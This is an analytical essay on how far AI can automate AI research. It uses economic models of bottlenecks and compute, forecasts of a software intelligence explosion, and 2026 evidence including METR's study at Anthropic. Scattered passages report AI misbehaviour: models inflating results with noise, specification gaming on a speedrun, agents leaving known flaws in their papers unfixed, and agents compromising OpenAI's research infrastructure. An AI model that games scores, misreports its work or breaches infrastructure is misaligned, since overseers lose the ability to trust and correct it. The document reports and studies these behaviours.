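Improving a weak step is worth more when the other steps are good. Raising the weak step from 0.5 to 0.95 adds 28 percentage points if the other nine are at 0.95, but only 6 points if they are at 0.8. So as AI gets better at its share of the research, the quality of human judgment makes a bigger difference to a lab's results.

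Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs don't make one good one. If that held for AI research, a lab couldn't make up for mediocre agents by running thousands of them. But the assumption fails when the lab can reliably test which attempt is best. If an agent succeeds one time in five, twenty independent attempts will include at least one success about 99% of the time. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment benefited from this ability to test many attempts.

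In Kremer's model, the best workers do the last steps of a sequential process, where a mistake wastes all the earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. By the same reasoning, a lab should put its best people on the last checks before an expensive training run.

Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* applies the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses.

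This can make AI worth using even when it does a task slightly worse than a person. Suppose a researcher does ten tasks at a quality of 0.8 each, so the project achieves 11% of its maximum value (0.8¹⁰). With twice the time per task, the researcher could reach 0.9. If AI takes over five of the tasks at a quality of 0.75 and the researcher spends the freed time on the other five, the project achieves 14% (0.75⁵ × 0.9⁵).

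The benefit disappears if the lab uses the freed time to take on more projects. Reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study had far more new code to review and approved about twice as much of it without comment, so each change probably got less attention.

Human tasks may also disappear several at a time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as one chain. If AI does the first and third of three steps, it may make sense for AI to do the second as well, even if a person would do it better, because the trouble of handing the work over and back may outweigh the benefit of the person's skill. The share of a lab's work left to humans could therefore stay at 10% for a long time and then drop suddenly.

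### What eight times more code implies

Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer offers a test of these ideas. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else has sped up, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain to a factor of 2. In July 2026, Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to the same figure and estimated a larger overall gain, though others at METR disagree with that estimate.

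Uplift here means how much faster all of a researcher's activities would have to go to be as useful as the AI. The simplest of the models, called Cobb-Douglas, gives

uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula makes a particular assumption about how well extra code can stand in for other work, such as thinking and writing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. High values mean that one can easily replace the other, and Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. Kwa tried a range of values:

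| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will shift time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for output to rise eightfold, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good replacement, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same eightfold rise.

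If σ were zero, code output could not even have tripled, because researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa also thinks it implausible that coding became more than 23 times faster per hour, which implies that σ is at least 0.5. So Amdahl's law seems too strict for this kind of work, if each line of new code is worth as much as a line of the old.

Kwa's estimate is probably too high. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. The estimate falls to about 2 if we take a middle figure of 1.8 and assume that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. Researchers also generate things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies in a project. Some may write more code because it has become more fun.

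Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suspects that useful code has increased closer to 2.5 times than 8 times, which by the same formula would mean an uplift of only 1.6. Anthropic could narrow this large gap by measuring how much of its new code people use.

### Much more code, a few more releases

The best evidence on what happens to all this code comes from ordinary software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, from 2022 to 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

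The developers adopted three generations of tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved bundles of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gains shrank at each stage on the way to a finished product:

| Measure | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
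|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who still have to review the code and launch the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. With that elasticity, in a simple model with two equally important inputs, unlimited AI output would raise total output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same.

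An elasticity of 0.25 is well below Kwa's minimum of 0.5, but it applies to the successive stages of releasing software, while Kwa's applies to the mix of activities in a researcher's day. The GitHub data support Rush's doubts about counting lines of code, since 17 times as many lines came with fewer than three times as many commits.

An AI lab may also have less trouble than these developers turning code into something useful, because a script for an experiment only has to run and nobody needs to release it. Some developers may also have had no reason to release more. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, the kind that matters most here. A lab's true gain is probably well above 30% and well below eightfold.

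### When researchers have to wait for chips

More productive researchers still need experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a rough formula for progress in algorithms:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If everyone works ten times as fast and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 3.5 times faster, because 10^0.55 is about 3.5. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

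The exponents are an informed guess, and Redwood Research considers quite different ones plausible:

| Exponents (labour, compute) | Progress with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 5 times | 25 times |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 3.5 times | 13 times |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 2 times | 4 times |

AI progress also depends on larger training runs, which faster researchers do nothing to enlarge. Redwood Research attributes about a third of progress to them. On that estimate, ten times the labour would make overall progress about 2.7 times faster, and doubling the overall rate would take 5.3 times the labour. Researchers at a company can therefore become more than twice as productive without AI progress doubling. Kwa's uplift of 2.8, for example, would speed up research on algorithms by a factor of less than 1.8.

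In this formula, more labour always helps a bit. Other models have a hard ceiling, because past some point an extra researcher has nothing to run an experiment on. The ceiling depends on the elasticity between labour and compute. If the two matter equally at the start and compute stays fixed, the fastest possible progress, even with unlimited labour, is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times today's rate:

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Highest possible speed |
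|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.9 | about 500 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. A lab that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per researcher. The labs did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.6, which means there is no ceiling.

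But frontier models also grew, so an experiment at close to full size needed far more chips in 2024 than in 2014. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw computing power, and found an elasticity of about zero. With an elasticity of zero, extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

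The two results are very far apart, and the data can't settle which is right because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second result.

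How much scarce computing power slows the loop depends a lot on how much a lab can learn about a large model from small experiments. A lab whose research computing is a third of its training computing can't complete even one full-size test run. If experiments a thousandth of that size are just as informative, it can run more than 300 of them instead.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that scarce computing power sets a low limit on how much research can speed up. Many economic estimates of the elasticity come from industries such as manufacturing, where the ratio of workers to equipment varied by a factor of about two, while an AI lab's labour could grow by a factor of thousands. Those estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter ones. In a survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers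 was that progress would be six times faster if every employee were as good as the best one.

The most important reply is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many tests of a given quality, so the supply of experiments isn't fixed. A sceptic would answer that tests must keep pace with the frontier, which also requires more computing power over time. Forethought points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, yet algorithms kept improving.

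That record is good evidence that labs have not already hit a ceiling. It is weaker evidence about a lab with a thousand times more labour, because labs in those years were also hiring quickly and may have got by with smaller experiments while those were still useful. Forethought itself expects a chip shortage to matter little at first and perhaps a lot later.

### When would progress sustain itself?

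Even with enough chips, each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Researchers can discover an idea only once, and they have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and can quickly clear the low branches, but the remaining apples are higher up.

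METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% cut in training time on the NanoGPT Speedrun cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Halving the training time would take 69 such steps, or about $170,000 if the cost per step stayed the same. With diminishing returns, the cost per step would keep rising.

AI could overcome this if each improvement supplied more than enough extra research to find the next one. Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and twice the efficiency means twice as much research per month. If the first doubling of total research takes a year, the following ones take:

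| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| 1.07 | 11.4 months | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 | 1.5 |

When the value is above 1, progress keeps accelerating with no new chips or people, which economists call a software intelligence explosion. When it is below 1, progress slows down. If the value is only just above 1, the explosion is very slow, at least at the start.

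*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates r at 1.07. AI efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading labs about 2.4-fold. The 95% range for r is 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are compatible with anything from a clear slowdown to a rapid explosion.

The estimate's second condition is that the share of research people still do shrinks fast enough not to hold back the rest. Tadepalli estimates how fast it shrinks by combining METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. By this calculation, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people start with 50% of the work, three doublings would reduce their share to 20%, then 8%, then about 3%.

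To keep the loop from slowing, AI has to both become more efficient and take over new tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. If it only takes over new tasks, the lab has to spread the same chips over more and more work.

In this model, the share of work done by people approaches zero but never reaches it, and progress can still accelerate the whole time. A software intelligence explosion could therefore happen with people still in the loop, but their share of the work would have to shrink rapidly.

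Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, the human remainder shrank fast enough but efficiency grew too slowly. Tadepalli stresses that the inputs are too uncertain to treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of them could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold.

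The figure for how fast human work disappears may be optimistic too. It assumes that tasks are hard for AI because they are long. Some of what people still do in AI labs is short but hard to check, such as deciding whether a surprising result is worth following up. AI that can complete longer programming tasks might not take over much of that work. If so, human work could be a tighter limit than efficiency, although the simulations suggest that the reverse is usually true.

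### Chips, power and buildings

These estimates hold the number of chips fixed, but Kwa puts the growth in AI computing power at about threefold a year. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.45, that growth alone makes research 1.6 times more productive each year. If new chips stopped arriving, a lab would have to multiply its labour by about 2.5 every year to compensate.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress as even more dependent on computing power. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, so a horizon that doubles every four months would double every eight instead.

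Adding chips takes a lot of work outside the lab. Chip plants are already heavily automated, but people have to build the data centres, connect them to the grid and supply the electricity. Better software can help design a building or plan a power line, but people still have to pour the concrete and lay the cable.

Construction also meets few of the conditions that made factory tasks easy to automate. Each site has its own ground, weather and grid connection, and workers have to fit long, flexible cables into spaces that differ between buildings. The work often needs permits too, so officials can delay it however good the machines are.

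*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes physical work in a similar formula for technological progress in general. It gives thinking an exponent of 0.7, based on labour's share of American research spending, and gives physical labour and equipment the other 0.3. Ten times as much thinking would then produce about five times as much research effort. The paper also predicts that rapid technological progress will eventually speed up industry, making chips and power stations quicker to build.

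Until then, builders and chip makers take no part in a lab's research but limit how fast the lab can grow. Even a lab that used only its existing chips would need technicians to replace failed parts.

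## Which parts of AI research does the factory record predict will stay human longest?

The table below ranks the stages of AI research by rating how well each one meets the six conditions that explain why robots weld cars but people still wire them. The ratings are rough judgments, and several could be a step higher or lower, but the top and bottom rows are fairly clear.

| Stage | Uniform inputs | Tolerates small variation | Changes rarely | Automatic checking | Recovers from exceptions | Savings exceed integration | Prediction |
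|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning against a fixed score | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Early |
| Writing code | partly | partly | partly | yes | yes | yes | Early |
| Designing experiments | partly | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes | Middle |
| Running large training jobs | partly | no | no | partly | partly | yes | Middle |
| Interpreting noisy results | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly | Middle |
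| Choosing problems | no | partly | no | no | no | partly | Late |
| Judging what has no score | no | partly | no | no | no | partly | Late |
| Handling new failures | no | no | no | partly | no | yes | Late |

Tuning against a fixed score means making something faster, cheaper or more accurate when a program can measure the result. It resembles spot welding because the goal stays the same and every attempt gets a clear result. Choosing which problems to work on is very different, because feedback is slow and automating the choice would save few working hours.

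Fixing a new failure meets most of the conditions poorly, but the fix is easier to check, since anyone can see whether a crashed program is running again.

The table leaves out approving new models, which people may keep by choice, and building data centres, which is physical work.

### Does the evidence of 2026 fit the order?

| Stage | Prediction | Evidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Early | Claude made training code 52 times faster in a test by Anthropic | Good |
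| Writing code | Early | Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May | Good |
| Designing experiments | Middle | The best model needed less than half the computing of Jaffe and Sherburn's best experts, on problems that people had chosen | Earlier than predicted |
| Running large jobs | Middle | Agents at OpenAI do more and more of the monitoring, but people still step in | Good |
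| Interpreting noisy results | Middle | Models in Owen and Bye's test used noise to inflate their results, but other agents measured it carefully | Mixed |
| Choosing problems | Late | People still set research priorities at OpenAI | Good so far |
| Judging what has no score | Late | In the shadow evaluations, agents knew about flaws in their papers but didn't properly fix them | Good |
| Handling new failures | Late | Claude traced a crash of tens of thousands of training jobs in about two hours | Poor for obvious failures |

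Tuning is well suited to automation, but somebody still has to check the scores. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to cut the time needed to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the best existing program, which took 1.98 seconds, but Claude Fable 5 set a new record. As the title suggests, it also led at specification gaming, which means meeting the wording of a goal while missing its purpose.

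Experimental design has moved faster than the factory record would predict. To check whether the models in TasteVal had only tuned known recipes, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model search the literature and label 540 final submissions by originality. None contained an invented component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions, of which 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a component. So people had no visible advantage in invention, at least on projects of this length.

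The evidence on noisy results conflicts. In the strongest human attempts at TasteVal, people first measured how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

The AI company Prime Intellect saw better habits in about 100 attempts by agents at a training speedrun. It gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise, and in 62 attempts they measured the noise themselves. In 42 attempts they also discovered that repeating a training run gives slightly different results even with the same random starting point, because the chips' calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. Several models used this to detect smaller gains with the same amount of compute. The attempts in which agents measured the noise clustered near the top of the results,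 though stronger models may just be better at both measuring noise and the speedrun itself. Agents can do this part of a researcher's job, but in more than a third of the attempts they accepted the estimate without checking it.

The prediction does worst on new failures. Agents have already taken over much of the troubleshooting at Anthropic and OpenAI, years earlier than the factory record would suggest, probably because a crash is easy to notice and a restart shows whether the fix worked. Failures that nobody notices at first are harder, as when agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. Obvious failures therefore fit better in the middle group, with only hidden ones among the last to be automated.

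Some evidence suggests that choosing problems may not be the last part of AI research to be automated. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. This is a narrower skill than choosing a research direction, because somebody had already supplied the ideas and the benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on real staff tasks that included planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to people. That average also covers tasks such as graphic design, so it is weak evidence about planning alone.

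Toner and colleagues ranked AI research tasks without using factories. Their ladder runs from engineering at the bottom through conducting experiments, then proposing experiments, to strategy and leadership at the top. It agrees with the factory order at both ends, but this is a weak test because almost any sensible ranking would. The middle is more informative. Proposing experiments is high on the ladder because it takes experience, but under the six conditions it is easier to automate when a program can score the results. TasteVal supports the conditions, since models did very well at proposing experiments once they had a score to work with.

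### Safety research may keep people longest

Of the stages of AI research, judging work that has no score best fits the prediction, and some kinds of research involve much more of it than others. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. They argue that research on making models more capable is mostly easy to measure, because a lab can train a model, test it on a benchmark and adjust the training.

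Researchers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence about its safety, such as staged tests and experiments on weaker models. Combining this evidence is hard because studies by agents that run on the same model are likely to share mistaken assumptions.

Human researchers also make mistakes in this work, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an agent's mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones that judges miss. Agents may also make errors that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous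 model before anyone runs those experiments.

If this is right, the people who remain in AI research will mostly work on safety. A company that cared only about capability could then do without people sooner than a careful one, and nothing in the factory record suggests that it would have to bring them back.

### How software differs from a car plant

Much of what kept car assembly manual, such as threading cables and feeling whether a clip has engaged, has no counterpart in software, where agents work directly with text and code.

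AI models are also cheap to copy. A car maker that automates one wiring station has to buy the machine again for the next line, but a lab can run another copy of a model for the price of the computing. In TasteVal, an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chips and the other AI agents involved, while a human expert's attempt cost $9,123. With a gap that large, few research tasks will stay manual just because automating them would cost more than it saves, as many tasks did in car plants.

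An agent's freedom to retry a failed step also makes a big difference in a long chain. Suppose a project has 100 steps, each step works 99% of the time, and retries are independent:

| What happens after a failed step | Chance that the whole chain works |
|---|---|
| No retry | 37% |
| One retry, if the system notices half of all failures | 60% |
| One retry, if the system notices every failure | 99% |

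When a system can easily retry failed steps, it nearly eliminates the problem that made long production lines so fragile, but much of that fragility remains if the system can't tell that a step has failed.

Another difference is that the same AI model works at every stage of research. GM could buy a better welding robot without getting any better at fitting seats. A lab's new model may write better code, run experiments more reliably and interpret them better as soon as it arrives. The stages might then still be automated in the same order, but with much less time between the first and the last than the decades it has taken in car plants.

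The most serious objection to the comparison is that an automated AI research system can do much of its own integration work, whereas in factories people do it. They build the fixtures, program the robots and do it all again when the product changes. Policy Gradients points out that even FANUC's and Xiaomi's highly automated plants would need people to reprogram the robots after any change in the process. But at the workshop that Toner and colleagues held in July 2025, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. This is roughly like a robot making its own fixtures, although a person still decided that the lab needed the environments.

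### Where the comparison holds up

The product changes even faster in AI than in car making, since AI companies replace their models several times a year. Each new model can make old tests too easy, and it may find ways around checks that worked on its predecessor. So a lab has to keep rebuilding its tests and checks, which serve the same purpose as a factory's measuring equipment, and doing that well takes judgment that agents don't yet reliably have.

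Many research goals also lack a reliable measure. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of developments through June, finds that AI often produces plausible work faster than it can show that the work is correct. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, adds that the stages with the most autonomous activity don't always have the soundest checks. Labs may therefore be automating some stages before those stages meet the conditions, much as Volkswagen and GM did with final assembly.

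Failed trials become expensive when the trial is a large training run. Suppose a lab uses 100,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour, the price Jaffe and Sherburn use in their cost estimates. A hidden fault that spoils a week of training would waste $42 million, not counting the cost of the delay. The lab can't run the job twenty times and keep the best result, as agents do with small experiments. It also does few runs of that size, so neither people nor machines get much chance to learn what goes wrong.

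Humans need practice too. Bainbridge's warning about plant operators seems to be coming true for at least one Anthropic employee, who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why" and realizing they had lost track of the work. This is only one comment, but people will get less practice as agents take over the easy failures.

### Would automated research improve only what it can measure?

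In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may take over AI research but doubts that an isolated lab run by machines would quickly produce a system that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Models get good at what they practise, and companies still build much of that practice piece by piece. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, where an engineer may spend a week building one to fix a single weakness in a model. For most jobs, the text that models learn from describes the work but doesn't record anyone doing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary without any games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

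Reed expects neither more efficient learning nor simulation to solve this. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. A simulation doesn't help if the system can't check it against reality, and some facts don't exist yet, such as how customers will respond to a product that nobody has offered them. So scores would keep rising in the lab while the models stayed weak at most work outside it. The missing practice would have to come from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time and involves a lot of people.

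Other evidence supports this. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* says that researchers solve the areas they focus on, "not really by accident", and that labs pay as much as millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to public tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that, as of July, models showed little sign of learning from experience on EBR-bench, a test in which they repeatedly play a complex board game. This result is relevant because a natural reply to Reed is that a good enough system could learn on the job, as people do.

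The best reply is that skill might carry over from measured tasks to unmeasured ones. Anthropic says harder-to-measure abilities, such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, have so far followed the same upward curve as the rest. It expects the skills of systems that can automate AI research to transfer to other sciences. Toner and colleagues found experts split on this. They think the answer depends on how much data a system needs to learn a new task, and on whether simulations or automated laboratories can replace slow real-world trial and error.

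TasteVal includes a small direct test. Jaffe and Sherburn took four of their tasks and hid the scoring method, so the models had to build their own measures of progress:

| Computing efficiency relative to the best experts | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score roughly halved each model's efficiency, as we would expect from Reed's argument. But Opus 5.0's advantage over Opus 4.5 was about as large with the score hidden (about nine times as efficient) as with it visible (about eight times). Opus 5.0 was also better at building substitutes for the score. It often used public data chosen to resemble the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

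Four tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion, and neither drop was statistically significant. The tasks also still had a hidden score, and the models had rough information about what kind of result would score well. Winning an election or running a company is much less like anything a lab can test.

Reed's argument is stronger for those areas than for AI research. AI research is mostly done in code, its results can often be scored, and AI companies have more data about it than about any other job. AI systems could therefore keep building successors that are better at AI research, without human help, even if Reed is right about the rest of the economy. People would then matter mainly as users and customers, whose reactions show whether the new models are good at other work, and they wouldn't need to be in the lab for that.

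### Do labs redesign research to suit machines?

Manufacturers often made automation work by changing the product, as FANUC did when it removed every cable from its motor controller. Changing the workplace can matter just as much. Policy Gradients describes how factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors first kept the old layout, with machines crowded around a central power source. Productivity rose only a little until engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to follow the flow of work.

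Most AI agents still use code repositories, command lines and chat channels designed for people, and human reviewers check their code. This makes agents easy to adopt, just as a humanoid robot can work in a warehouse built for people. It may also mean that labs have yet to see the largest gains.

Companies have begun to redesign some research work so that machines can do it. Prime Intellect wrote its speedrun instructions for agents, in a file called program.md. Generating a thousand training environments turns vague goals into tasks that a program can score. Toner and colleagues describe companies using language models on a massive scale to make judgments that once needed a person, such as which training data to keep and whether a solution is correct. This gives a stage of research the automatic checking it lacked, much as chemically stiffening fabric lets a sewing robot grip it.

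A lab that replaces expert judgment with a model's ratings risks optimizing the score instead of the quality it was supposed to measure. A car designer who removes a cable can check the redesign by seeing whether the car still works. Higher ratings are harder to interpret, because the system may have improved or may have learned to produce what the model rates highly. Somebody therefore has to compare the ratings with independent evidence from time to time.

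A lab can also redesign its research by choosing different problems. If agents are much better at work that can be scored quickly, managers have a good reason to prefer such projects, and the share of work left to humans will shrink even if agents get no better at the rest. This could speed up progress for years, but it could also lead the lab to neglect questions that are slow to answer, which often include questions about safety.

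### Which conclusions survive a weaker comparison?

Some conclusions don't depend on factories. The effect of reliable checking on a long chain of steps follows from arithmetic, so it applies to code as well as cars. The finding that agents do best where a program can score their work comes from tests of AI research itself.

The factory record's timescale doesn't apply to AI research, because little of what slowed the automation of final assembly applies to software. The timescale is the weakest part of the comparison, so car plants' continued need for people is a poor reason to expect that AI labs will still need them in 2050. The claim that handling exceptions in general is automated last doesn't apply either, since agents already fix many of them.

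The factory record is a better guide to where AI research needs people than to whether a lab would realize in time that it had removed them too early. Tesla had to bring workers back because cars visibly failed to come off the line. A lab might get no such warning, because its models could keep scoring well while their research got worse in ways that no test measured. By the time anyone noticed, the people who could have fixed the problem might no longer understand the system.

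## How soon could the last people leave the loop?

Car makers spent decades trying to automate final assembly, but an AI lab can change much faster, so a forecast has to start with the labs. Outsiders rarely see inside them, but METR did in the autumn of 2026, when it studied whether research at Anthropic was speeding up and how much of any speedup was due to AI.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

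The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The points work like degrees on a thermometer, so a model with 150 points isn't twice as good as one with 75. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that on the public index, OpenAI's GPT-4o has 127 points and its later reasoning model o3 has 149.

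METR compared how many points models gained per year before and after October 2025:

| Models | New pace relative to the old one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's, with other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

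METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It says that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain the acceleration, though other non-AI factors probably helped in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Readers can check the 1.9 against a published chart, but Anthropic's redactions prevent them from checking the 80%. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

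METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR about "signs of life" there. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

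A larger model could produce a sudden jump that looks like faster progress. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a jump when Mythos Preview arrived, followed by a slope 1.6 times the old one. In that case, the continuing acceleration is smaller than METR's main estimate. dprkay thinks the pace has only recently doubled and was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026. Hiring may have contributed too. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes named it as one of the biggest factors.

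Another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, raises a more basic objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when the company began training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited that speed-up to coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have gained from the same training method a year later.

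This would explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4. It fits less well with what Anthropic's researchers told METR about their own work, and with how much of that work Claude now does. The late-2025 speed-up probably had several causes, and METR's 80% applies only to the current acceleration. But public data alone isn't enough to separate the effect of better training methods from the effect of AI doing the research.

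### More chips for experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that research has sped up but thinks AI accounts for less than half of the speedup. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips.

Tadepalli uses Redwood Research's formula, in which progress depends on labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes every researcher K times as productive and each extra chip costs the same as the last, a company gets the most for its money by also multiplying its experiment compute by K. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%.

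According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applying the formula to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra experiment compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

The weak point is the assumption that the price of chips stays constant. A company that wants more chips has to buy them or take them from customers and training runs, which may raise the price. But Barlark reports that the price would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute before AI's share reached 80%.

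*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending has grown about fourfold a year. That total covers serving customers and training models as well as running experiments, so it can't confirm Tadepalli's account.

Part of the disagreement is over how to classify the gain from extra chips. Anthropic may have bought them only because AI made them useful, and METR may have counted their effect as AI's. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because if chips supplied almost half of the AI-driven gain, progress would slow noticeably when a lab could no longer get more of them, however good its agents were.

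### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

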